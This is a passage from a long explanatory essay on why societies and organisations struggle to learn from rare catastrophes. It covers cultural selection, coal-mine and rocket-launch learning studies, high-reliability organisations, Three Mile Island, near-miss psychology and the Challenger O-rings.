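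Even without these obstacles, selection among nations would be slow. Waring and colleagues count about 200 nations and estimate that a generation of nations lasts about 250 years. At that rate, the 43 generations in the illustration would take nearly 11,000 years.

Waring and colleagues also call their theory new and untested, and ask for formal models of the single-planet problem. As it stands, the argument gives good reason to think that selection will not produce global safety rules, but less reason to think that people will fail to create them. Waring and colleagues concede that existing models leave out foresight, so people may solve shared problems more readily than the models predict. They also note that global agreements already exist, including the one that protects the ozone layer.

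### Traps that began as solutions

If competition rewards what works now, some of it may become dangerous later. Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, looked for what they call Anthropocene traps. The Anthropocene is the period in which human activity has come to dominate the Earth's environment. Such a trap begins as a useful adaptation, causes or threatens harm on a global scale, and becomes hard to leave.

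They use antibiotics to show the stages. Doctors first adopt the drugs, and then medicine and farming come to depend on them. Resistance spreads from country to country while poor monitoring hides it. By the time some infections resist every drug, health systems cannot do without antibiotics. The hidden stage matters most for learning because trade and distance separate people from the damage they cause, so a practice can fail globally while looking successful to everyone who follows it.

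The study lists 14 traps and concludes that 12 could be at an advanced stage. One is "existential technology", such as nuclear weapons, which arms races produce and nobody can easily give up. Another is "technological autonomy", the danger that people come to rely on automated systems that do not serve human needs. The study uses AI and robotics as its indicator for this trap and places it at an earlier stage than most, but growing.

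The figure of 12 out of 14 is an informed opinion. Ten co-authors proposed the traps, and three co-authors then rated the traps using data, published research and their own judgement. They describe the result as a first step. The list does not show that humanity has fallen into these traps, but the account of hidden damage adds to the single-planet problem, because connecting the world removes independent trials and can also make the remaining warnings harder to see.

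### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks cultural evolution has stopped working well in many areas besides the environment. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares it to driving. A car stays on the road only if the driver sees and steers well enough for its speed and the bends ahead. Similarly, a culture needs enough variety and strong enough selection for how fast it and its surroundings are changing.

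By Hanson's account, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures three hundred years ago. They changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. When one adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and a single elite culture now dominates the world. Because of peace and wealth, cultures hardly ever die. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

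Hanson makes an exception for behaviour that individuals and firms can easily vary on their own. Technology and business practices still improve at record rates. He worries about norms that people can change only together. Safety practices include both kinds. A factory can try a new checklist and its competitors can copy it, but a norm that nobody in the world may build a certain weapon can't be tested this way.

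Hanson's essay gives no measurements of how much variety or selection has declined. Its main example is falling fertility, because Hanson defines a maladaptive culture as one whose lineage eventually disappears. Barrett and Armstrong (2023) warn in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* against confusing what is adaptive with what is good. Revenge killing may be adaptive for someone who would otherwise look weak, even if everyone in the community would be better off without it. Arms races are similar, since neither side can safely stop alone.

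Restoring the old conditions would probably not help much with one-shot risks. Hanson considers dividing the world into small insular groups, or reviving poverty, war and disease, and acknowledges the severe harm this would cause. Wars and famines select for societies that can survive wars and famines, and would favour caution about a global catastrophe only by luck.

### Foresight, persuasion and local trials

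In the illustration, societies change only by dying, but real people can imagine a disaster and change what they do. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, distinguish blind forces from "agentic" ones, in which people's decisions shape what happens. They compare policy-making to the work of plant and animal breeders, who choose which variants to keep instead of leaving it to natural selection. They write that competition among planets belongs to science fiction, so "we are presumably on our own".

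Richerson and colleagues also describe mathematical models of growing populations with accumulating culture. In one set of these models, the most common stable outcome has no humans. The people in these models invent things when resources run short, but they never plan as a group. Richerson and colleagues conclude that deliberate planning is needed to counter the instability.

The model doesn't account for foresight, because it assumes that nobody understands the danger. But people who foresee a danger may not act in time. Richerson and colleagues cite the League of Nations and the United Nations as partly successful attempts to prevent war by collective choice. Each, however, was founded after a world war that many people survived and could learn from. A harder test is whether governments have ever made large sacrifices to prevent a kind of disaster that had never happened, which can only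 be answered by looking at history.

Hanson is sceptical, writing in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) that rapid changes in cultural norms are "not mostly driven by reason". Smith's review of the evidence, however, finds that individuals and groups do evaluate and redesign their norms where they can, but for self-interested reasons. This often benefits the whole group, especially when it is in conflict with another. Because humanity as a whole has no rival group, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues expect cooperation to be less stable at the global level than below it.

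Rules can also spread by persuasion. Suppose that in each generation 5% of the careless societies are persuaded to become careful, and none destroys itself. Careful societies then make up half of the total after about 12 generations instead of 43, because every conversion removes a careless society and adds a careful one. Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* presents a mathematical model in which norms that benefit a group spread quickly by imitation under plausible conditions.

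However, imitation does not always spread beneficial customs. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares it to contagion, since a custom can spread whether it helps or harms the people who adopt it. The Fijian fish taboos guarded against an illness that people already knew. When a risk has not caused any familiar harm, people who copy richer societies may copy their carelessness too.

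Argument can sometimes overcome this. In Richerson and colleagues' simple account, somebody proposes a new rule and recruits supporters, while others defend the old one. The defenders have an advantage because people know the benefits and drawbacks of existing arrangements better than those of a proposal. Opinion may shift gradually for years without effect, until the new rule's supporters have enough power and the rule changes suddenly. On climate change, polls suggest that most citizens favour action, but the fossil fuel industry and its supporters can still block all but small steps.

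So persuasion lets societies learn about a danger without casualties, but people still need some reason to believe the danger is real. Near misses and smaller accidents might give them one, if people interpret them correctly.

Cultural evolution could still work through local trials. The world has an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average, so Waring and colleagues expect selection to work far faster on companies than on nations. They are less hopeful about which traits it will favor. A country has some reason to look after its own territory, but a company can profit from damage that happens elsewhere or later. Among large corporations, those with higher revenue emit more carbon. Waring and colleagues therefore suggest using treaties, taxes and market regulation to change which companies succeed. Safer companies could then outcompete others, but someone would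 have to decide on the rules first.

Local trials work best when the failures are local too. If a hundred companies each run their plants differently, they will learn fairly soon from the fires which procedures are dangerous, and they can copy the safer ones. They cannot learn this way which procedure prevents an accident that would destroy all hundred companies at once.

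## How do organisations and governments learn when disasters are few?

Few organisations have enough disasters of their own to learn from. Coal mining is dangerous, but Peter Madsen, who studies how organisations learn from accidents, told BYU, his university, that a given American mine has a fatal accident only about once in 250 years. Most mine managers will retire without having had one. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations in this position can learn without waiting for more disasters. The "fewer" in their title refers to disasters that an organisation has never had.

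An organisation can retain lessons only through its people, records and habits. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, define organisational learning as people drawing conclusions from past events and building them into routines, such as rules, procedures and shared beliefs. Newcomers then follow the routines without having lived through the events behind them, much as children on Simeulue learned to run from a tsunami without ever having seen one.

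### Studying one accident closely

March and colleagues describe two routes. One is to experience a single event more richly, and Beck and Plowman (2009), in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, explain three ways to do this. People can notice more about an event while it is happening, by asking what it means and whether their own response has changed anything. They can collect interpretations from more colleagues, and from more varied ones. They can also compare preferences, since one department may see an outcome as a success while another sees it as a failure.

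NASA learned badly at first and then well from the space shuttle Columbia. In early 2003, video suggested that insulating foam had hit the underside of the shuttle's wing during launch. *Dealing with Unusual Experiences* (Garud, Dunbar and Bartel, 2010) describes how some engineers thought the piece looked larger than pieces that had fallen on earlier flights and wanted immediate tests. Others replied that foam had fallen on most flights without causing significant damage. NASA had once considered falling foam a danger in flight but had since reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The engineers who wanted tests failed to persuade the others, and the shuttle disintegrated on its way home, killing all seven crew.

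Investigators later gathered far more information. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes to NASA's operations, communications and management. People can evidently learn a great deal from one event if they put enough work into studying it. But NASA could have heard some of the engineers' doubts while the crew were still alive.

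Beck and Plowman think middle managers could have helped, because they deal with both the technical staff and the leadership. They could bring out conflicting views early and combine them later. The proposal is plausible, but it rests on theory and on a case in which middle managers did not do this. Beck and Plowman do not compare organisations that worked this way with others that did not.

The other route is to simulate experience. A *near-history* starts from a near miss. The year before Columbia was lost, the shuttle Atlantis also shed a piece of foam at launch, but it landed safely and NASA investigated very little. Had engineers treated that flight as a disaster that nearly happened, they would have had a case to study in time. (People often find such escapes reassuring instead.)

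A *hypothetical history* is imagined from the start. An engineer might suppose that a large piece of foam hits the front edge of the wing, then work out whether it makes a hole, what hot gas would do to the wing during re-entry, and whether anyone could rescue the crew. After the disaster, investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel and knocked out a hole about 40 centimetres across, a test NASA could have done years earlier.

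Levitt and March see a political advantage in imagined accidents. After a real accident, people argue about responsibility and liability, which makes it harder to agree on what happened. An imagined accident avoids these disputes because no one is liable for it, but the people who imagine it may get it wrong.

### Agreed lessons and correct lessons

March and colleagues distinguish a *reliable* lesson from a *valid* one. A lesson is reliable if people in the organisation share it and hold to it over time. It is valid if it describes the world correctly, so that people can use it to predict and control what happens.

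At NASA, the belief that foam was a maintenance problem was reliable (widely shared) but not valid (accurate). The worried engineers had a more accurate view, but too few people shared it for it to have any effect. An organisation needs both qualities, since people cannot act together on a lesson that half of them reject. The two aims can conflict, because asking more people for their interpretation makes it more likely that somebody will be right but less likely that everybody will agree.

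Agreeing on a wrong explanation matters more when disasters are rare. If an airline is wrong about why it loses luggage, it will probably find out within a week. A wrong explanation for a disaster that comes once in 50 years may become part of the training manual before another disaster tests it. March and colleagues write that the methods they observed do not guarantee agreement, valid knowledge or even the organisation's survival.

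Levitt and March call it *superstitious learning* when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood how their actions relate to the results. It tends to occur when the result would have been much the same whatever they did. People in an organisation that always succeeds credit whatever routines they happened to adopt first, while people in one that always fails keep replacing routines in search of one that works. Companies also promote managers with good results, who then overestimate how well they can control risk.

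Rare accidents create these conditions almost automatically. Suppose a coal mine has a 1 in 250 chance of a fatal accident each year, and its manager doubles that risk by abandoning a precaution. The mine's chance of getting through the next 20 years without a fatal accident falls from about 92% to 85%. The manager will most likely retire with a clean record, sincerely believing that the precaution was a waste of money. Henrich's imagined Tukanoan mother reasoned the same way about manioc.

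Making many changes does not help much either. Levitt and March argue that when an organisation keeps adjusting its routines, it changes the situation before anyone has understood it, and so tends to drift at random. They recommend fewer or smaller changes, though people then learn less about the alternatives they did not try.

### Learning from other people's accidents

An organisation with few accidents can study those of others, but Levitt and March warn that such vicarious learning can seem better supported by evidence than it is. If five companies follow the same manufacturer's advice, their experience is much weaker evidence than five independent opinions. Some of what a company hears from its neighbours may even be information it originally gave them.

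Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, measured both kinds of learning in American coal mining. The data, from the federal mine safety agency, covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. Madsen estimated how a mine's risk of a fatal accident changed after an earlier accident there or elsewhere.

| Earlier event | Risk of a fatal accident afterwards | How long the effect lasted |
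|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% lower | Two years, then fading to nothing by about the fifth year |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% lower | One year |
| Fatal accident at another US mine | About 2.5–3% lower | Stronger after three or four years, then fading |

The 2.5% may be the most important figure in the table, because it applies to so many mines. If 1,000 mines each had a fatal accident every 250 years on average, there would be about four accidents a year in total, and a 2.5% reduction would bring this down to 3.9. The 85% reduction at the mine that had the accident would prevent only about 0.003 accidents a year. Vicarious learning would therefore prevent about 30 times as many accidents, although nobody at any one mine could notice the difference.

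Madsen could not determine why the risk fell, but thought an accident reminded miners of precautions they already knew. The effect at other mines strengthened later, probably because of stricter regulation. Turnover seems to explain why mines forget, since 37% of their employees leave each year. If they leave at random, only about a tenth of those present at an accident remain after five years. The Czech villages also forgot their floods as the witnesses disappeared, but more slowly.

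The 85% is a rough figure because it is calculated from a small number of accidents. At the average rate, the mines behind all 938 accidents would together have only seven or eight more in the following two years. The real number is probably higher, because large mines have more accidents, but it is still small. Most of these accidents were also not officially disasters, a term the mine safety agency reserves for accidents that kill at least five people.

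Rocket launches give a clearer contrast between success and failure. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to *strategy+business*. They used a statistical model to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail afterwards, and they learned more from failure than from success.

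After a year, organisations also retained more of what they had learned from failures (an estimated 89%) than from successes (34%). If knowledge went on fading at those rates, 56% of what they learned from failures would remain after five years, and less than 1% of what they learned from successes. Madsen and Desai suggest that a failure makes people look for errors and write down the reasons, while success makes them complacent. They found that organisations learned little from small failures and near misses.

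Even a well-documented failure can happen again. The Space Review recounts how a wiring fault destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986. Teams inspected the wiring of other rockets, learned more from tests about how insulation wears through, and developed tools to protect the wires before launch. Twelve years later the same type of fault destroyed another rocket.

### A problem with the statistics

The launch study may also have overestimated how much organisations learn. Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that the kind of model the study used can indicate learning even in random data.

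Such a model relates each new result to the running totals of past successes and past failures. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of successes grows. Each failure therefore comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch, so successes appear to make failure more likely. But the overall failure rate has not changed, so an opposite effect must offset this one in the model, and accumulated failures appear to make the organisation safer.

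The usual tests of statistical significance do not reveal the error because they are unreliable for running totals of this kind. Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of random results in which nobody could have learned anything. When they applied the model to these sets, it produced a statistically significant learning effect far more often than the one time in twenty expected by chance.

They then applied the model to American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. The results suggested that hospitals learned from failure, but replacing the real deaths with random ones doubled the apparent learning. They found no sign of learning with a simpler method that considered only whether the previous patient had died within a day. If anything, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was higher after such a death, at about 1.9% instead of 1.2%, though the margin of error was wide.

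Bennett and Snyder say that this does not refute the earlier studies, because the extra variables in those studies may have reduced the problem. But a prize committee called the flaw fundamental, according to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, and judged that close studies of a few organisations are more informative than large samples when researchers have not corrected for it. Those close studies mostly find that organisations seldom learn from failure.

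The coal-mine study is not among the examples that Bennett and Snyder list. The artefact they describe comes from totals that never shrink, so it also seems less likely to explain an effect that appears after an accident and fades within five years. There is therefore fair evidence that a fatal accident makes people more careful for a few years, and weaker evidence that organisations keep getting safer over decades by learning from their failures.

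### When nobody has failed yet

These studies all depend on counting failures. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley became interested in organisations that could not safely learn from failures, because a single error might be catastrophic. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. The political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that these organisations ran dangerous systems with remarkably few serious failures. Researchers came to call them *high-reliability organisations*.

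La Porte and Consolini found that such organisations change how they make decisions as the pressure rises. On a carrier, orders normally follow rank, but when many aircraft are landing in quick succession, authority passes to whoever knows the task best, even someone quite junior. In an emergency, everyone switches to a response they have rehearsed many times.

People also report their own mistakes. In a story researchers often retell, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. He reported the loss, and the crew sent all airborne planes to land bases until they found the tool. The next day his commanders praised him at a ceremony on deck.

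In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick suggested that imagination, simulations, stories and other people's experience could replace trial and error in such places. A story about an accident lets listeners imagine going through it without anyone being hurt. His proposal closely resembles March and colleagues' second route, but Weick thought some organisations already did this well.

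The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems cannot be run safely forever because they combine two features. The first is *complexity*, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The second is *tight coupling*, where each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to step in. A system with both will sooner or later have an accident, however careful its staff. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them inevitable, not because they happen often.

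Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, say the dispute is between researchers who think accidents in such systems are inevitable and those who think vigilance and early intervention can avoid them. Behind this is a more specific disagreement about control. Perrow thought that complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, that tightly coupled systems need central command, and that no organisation can have both at once. The aircraft carriers that La Porte and Consolini studied seem to get around this by switching between the two. Weick answered that a strong shared culture lets people act independently and still do what headquarters would have wanted.

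The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Nobody had started a nuclear war by accident, which seemed to support high reliability theory, but in the archives Sagan found a long series of dangerous incidents, some of which began with the safeguards.

One safeguard was a B-52 bomber that circled the early-warning radar base at Thule, in Greenland. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or its communications had merely broken down. In January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The people who added the safeguard had not foreseen that if the bomber hit the base and one of its bombs exploded, commanders in America would lose contact with the base and the aircraft together, just as they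 would expect to in an attack.

Sagan also gave reasons why organisations fail to learn from such incidents. The causes are often ambiguous, and leaders favour explanations that protect their own position. People at the scene keep quiet because they expect punishment. Secrecy prevents those who know about an incident from telling others who could learn from it, including people in the same organisation.

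There is some evidence that ordinary companies assign blame too often. The management researcher Amy Edmondson, whom Bennett and Snyder quote, asked executives how many failures in their organisations really deserved blame, and they usually said 2–5%. When she asked how many were treated as blameworthy, they said 70–90%. These are guesses, but executives have little reason to exaggerate in that direction. Madsen similarly recommended that mine investigators concentrate more on what happened and less on whom to punish.

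A good safety record cannot settle the dispute, because Perrow could say that the organisation has not been running long enough to have an accident. After an accident, high-reliability researchers could say that the organisation was not truly reliable. La Porte objected to Sagan that these researchers had never claimed that good management rules out accidents. They had described how some organisations keep failures rare, and the money and effort this takes. If so, the two sides agree more than they seem to, but Perrow thought some technologies, including nuclear power, were not worth the remaining risk.

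The term "high-reliability organisation" is also now applied to work fairly different from landing jets on a ship. Kutsch and colleagues interviewed 103 managers at a large European defence organisation about how they responded to near misses and accidents. The researchers acknowledge that failures there do not generally threaten lives immediately, and that the managers often lack direct control over the technology.

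The original reliable organisations had an enormous amount of practice. American air traffic controllers handle tens of thousands of flights a day. A carrier may land an aircraft every minute or so during busy operations, and the crew see at once whether each landing went well. Controllers and crews avoid catastrophic errors partly because they make and correct so many small ones. Many people also died before the methods became this good. In 1967 a fire on the carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 men, and the Navy changed how it trained sailors to fight fires.

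Crews in the nuclear forces that Sagan studied flew, guarded and maintained the weapons every day, and could become very good at it. But they could only rehearse their most important task, deciding whether a warning was real and how to respond. No exercise could fully show how they would behave if they believed a warning. One-shot risks are more like this case than like the flight deck.

### When a disaster changes the law

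Governments deal with more kinds of danger than companies do, and they can make everyone follow a lesson. But lawmakers can pass a law about a disaster without learning anything from it. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), the political scientist Thomas Birkland proposed a way to tell whether they have learned. He looked at whether the problem gets more attention from lawmakers and the press after a disaster, whether interested groups mobilise, whether people then seriously discuss what caused the disaster and what might prevent another, and whether the government adopts a policy that follows from that discussion.

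If the answer is no at an early stage, the disaster probably changes little. If a new law appears without discussion of causes, its supporters may have copied it from elsewhere or had it ready for years. Birkland was therefore cautious about official reports on "lessons learned". In a 2009 article he called many of them fantasy documents, because officials produce them quickly to show they have acted, and often nobody checks later whether the lessons were right or were applied.

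Birkland's test can detect a serious attempt to learn, but it cannot show that the lesson is correct. In March and colleagues' terms, it is better evidence of agreement than of validity. When disasters are rare, the only direct way to check validity may be to see whether the lesson holds in the next one.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, passes the test fairly well. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down as designed, and a relief valve opened to let out excess pressure but then stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water poured out for more than two hours. Operators misread their instruments, thought the system contained too much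 water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped.

Almost the same thing had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same type of valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they realised their mistake after about 20 minutes. In early 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that at higher power the core might well have been damaged, and asked the company to send operators new instructions. Its staff had learned the correct lesson, but the company had still not sent the instructions when the accident at Three Mile Island began.

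President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported within seven months. It blamed people and institutions more than equipment. The industry and its regulator had concentrated on large, dramatic breakdowns and neglected small ones that operators could make worse. They also had no systematic way to collect and share lessons from the plants' daily operation.

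The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required better training for operators, clearer control rooms, an engineer on each shift to advise during emergencies, and evacuation planning with local authorities. These measures clearly followed from the discussion of causes, as Birkland's test requires.

The companies that ran nuclear plants went further on their own, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, visit each site and grade it. INPO also collects fault reports from every plant and warns the other plants about the important ones, so that an event like the one at Davis-Besse would no longer remain in one manufacturer's files.

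Joseph Rees titled his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because each member's future depended on the others' safety. The public did not distinguish between good and bad nuclear companies, so another serious accident anywhere might have shut them all down. The best-run company therefore had a selfish reason to help the worst-run one. Levitt and March observe that firms share what they know less readily when they would lose a competitive advantage by doing so. Most American electricity companies were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they had little such advantage to lose.

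INPO relied heavily on embarrassment. It kept its grades from the public but revealed them to the heads of the other companies, who met every year. Confidentiality encouraged plant staff to be frank, although it also prevented outsiders from checking how strict INPO was. The grades also had some financial effect through insurance.

Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO, the industry's own body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a severe letter to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives left. INPO was more persuasive once the regulator had shown that it could close a plant.

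Operations improved. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. INPO and the new federal rules arrived at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed. The system also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

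Nuclear companies depended on each other's safety well before 1979, and the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse gave them a chance to act on this before a serious accident. But they didn't found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) until nine months after Three Mile Island, when one company had a half-melted reactor and the others could see what another accident might cost them.

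## Do near misses teach caution or complacency?

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 did not seriously harm the reactor. The plant's owners could take this as proof that trained operators catch such faults in time. They could also conclude that they were lucky the reactor was running at low power. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first reading of a near miss *resilient* and the second *vulnerable*. The facts of a near miss rarely determine which reading people choose, and their choice affects what they do next.

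After a disaster, earlier near misses seem like obvious signs of vulnerability. Tinsley writes that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, and that organisations often fail to learn from them. But investigators who search the records of a plant that has exploded will nearly always find an earlier close call, and they seldom search the records of plants that haven't exploded, which may have had just as many. It is better to ask how people react to a near miss before they know what follows it.

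### Experiments on narrow escapes

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, escaped failure only by chance in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager who failed. The NASA employees and contractors judged much as the students did. Dillon and Tinsley see a missed opportunity, because nobody asks the manager to explain decisions that nearly lost the mission.

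Dillon and Tinsley's next experiments tested whether a near miss also changes what people choose. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it when the weather might damage its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on how often the wheels failed, but those who were also given a paragraph about earlier near misses took more risk.

People react similarly to storms. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that learning about past near misses made people less likely to buy flood insurance. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. After a hurricane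 that hurt nobody, for example, a homeowner might hear that the house was untouched, or that a tree fell where the family usually parks. The pattern held for evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of real expertise.

Describing a near miss in alarming terms removes the false reassurance and brings people back to roughly the level of caution they would have shown if they had never heard of the near miss. There is less evidence that such a description makes anyone more careful than that.

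Real escapes don't always breed complacency either. In 1996 many South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. In a study that Dillon recounts, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter examined whether this made people ignore the next hurricane, Fran, and found that the needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions. In Florida, however, residents of flood-prone areas said they were less worried about flooding after Hurricane Dorian missed the state in 2019, though people who worry less may still leave when told to.

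People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that helped predict how individuals would react to a narrowly avoided disaster. Interpretations can also change. According to *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, people come to feel over time that a failed terrorist attack was less close to succeeding than they first thought, which partly explains why they worry less about similar attacks.

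### Is survival evidence of safety?

The reassured participants' reaction may be defensible, because surviving a close call is some evidence that the danger is smaller than one feared. Ignoring that evidence would also be a mistake.

Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose engineers discover a fault and do not know whether it causes a disaster one time in 10 or one time in 100. They consider the two equally likely, so they put the danger at 5.5% each time the fault occurs. Each harmless occurrence favours the milder possibility by a ratio of

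0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

After one escape, the engineers should lower their estimate from 5.5% to about 5.3%. After ten escapes, they should lower it to about 3.5%. The defence is therefore correct, but a single escape should reassure them very little.

The fault's appearance is also evidence, usually that the vehicle is more dangerous than expected. Suppose the engineers had expected the fault on one flight in 1,000, and it appeared on ten of the first 20. The danger per flight is the chance of the fault multiplied by the chance that the fault causes a disaster. Before the first flight, the engineers would have put this danger at about 1 in 18,000. After ten harmless faults, they should put it at about 1 in 57, even though every flight landed safely. Each fault now seems less likely to cause a disaster, but faults are so much more common than expected that the estimated danger per flight is about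 300 times higher.

Someone who already knows how often a fault leads to disaster should not draw any comfort from escapes. Participants in the rover experiment had the failure data in front of them, so the extra paragraph gave them little reason to take more risk. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants had nevertheless revised the odds. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. A driver can believe that texting at the wheel is as dangerous as ever and still be less nervous about it after the hundredth message. (Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules, but they call this speculation.)

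The defence is stronger outside the laboratory, where people seldom have good failure data and may have only their own escapes as evidence. How much they can learn about the risk of catastrophe from a long run of escapes is a separate statistical question, but the reassurance people felt in these experiments does not seem to come from statistical reasoning.

### Why rare disasters carry too little weight

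Near misses are part of a more general problem with learning from experience. When people read about a small chance of a large loss, they tend to take it seriously. In one classic study, 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss is the same. When people instead learn about a risk by taking it repeatedly, they usually act as if the rare outcome hardly mattered.

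*Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) describes an experiment that shows both tendencies in the same people. Participants chose 25 times between a certain payment of 2 and a gamble with a 1% chance of paying 101 and a 99% chance of paying 1, so both options were worth 2 on average. In the first five rounds, when they had only the description, participants took the gamble 55% of the time. After that, they saw the results of each choice, and the gamble mostly paid 1. These results gave them no new information about the odds, but the share choosing the gamble fell to 41%.

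Erev and Marx attribute this to reliance on small samples. People seem to base a decision on a few past occasions rather than all their experience. For example, pressing a button might earn 1 point 90% of the time and lose 10 points otherwise, for a small average loss. Someone who recalls five past presses has a 59% chance (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) of recalling no loss, which makes pressing look like a sure gain. If the loss came only once in 1,000 presses, that chance would be 99.5%. Models that assume small samples have won four competitions to predict people's choices.

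Erev and Marx report that a rare outcome had the least influence three rounds later and the most 11 to 16 rounds later. Simple forgetting does not explain the results, since it would make people most careful straight after a loss. They suggest that people look for past occasions that resemble the present one. Few past occasions include a very recent loss, so just after a loss people rely on about five examples instead of about 44, and five can easily mislead them.

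Losing 10 points in a laboratory experiment is a poor model of losing colleagues. In the coal mines Madsen studied, the effect of a fatal accident was strongest in the first two years. Small samples should affect managers more if they have never seen the disaster. A near miss makes this worse because people remember it as another success. Warnings then help less, because people who have already taken a risk with good results are more inclined to keep taking it, even after someone explains the danger properly.

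This suggests using penalties that people will experience. Erev and Marx describe an attempt to reduce cheating in university exams. When a student seemed to be looking around, the supervisors moved the student to the front row, which took up about a minute of the student's time, instead of preparing evidence for a severe punishment. Cheating fell. A factory could likewise impose a small penalty for every skipped check, whether or not anything goes wrong.

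### Challenger and Columbia

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle Challenger. The term means gradually coming to accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The designers did not expect gas to reach the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas reached one ring and wore part of it away. Engineers investigated and calculated that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still seal the joint. They therefore treated the damage as acceptable, and later compared new damage with earlier damage instead of the original design. In 1985 gas burned right through one of the main rings and began to wear away its backup.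 NASA placed a restriction on launches that was meant to last until it had dealt with the problem, but waived it for every flight that followed.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, advised against launching the next morning because the cold would stiffen the boosters' rubber seals. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

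The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, objected to the idea that the partly eroded O-rings had shown a margin of safety. The rings were not designed to erode, so the erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint. He compared NASA's reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

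The earlier flights linked ring damage to cold, but the engineers could see this only if they included the flights without damage. In the debate before Challenger's launch, which was forecast to be below freezing, they concentrated on flights with damaged rings. Some of those had taken off in warm weather, so the evidence against cold looked weak. The commission included the undamaged flights too. It found damaged rings on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or colder.

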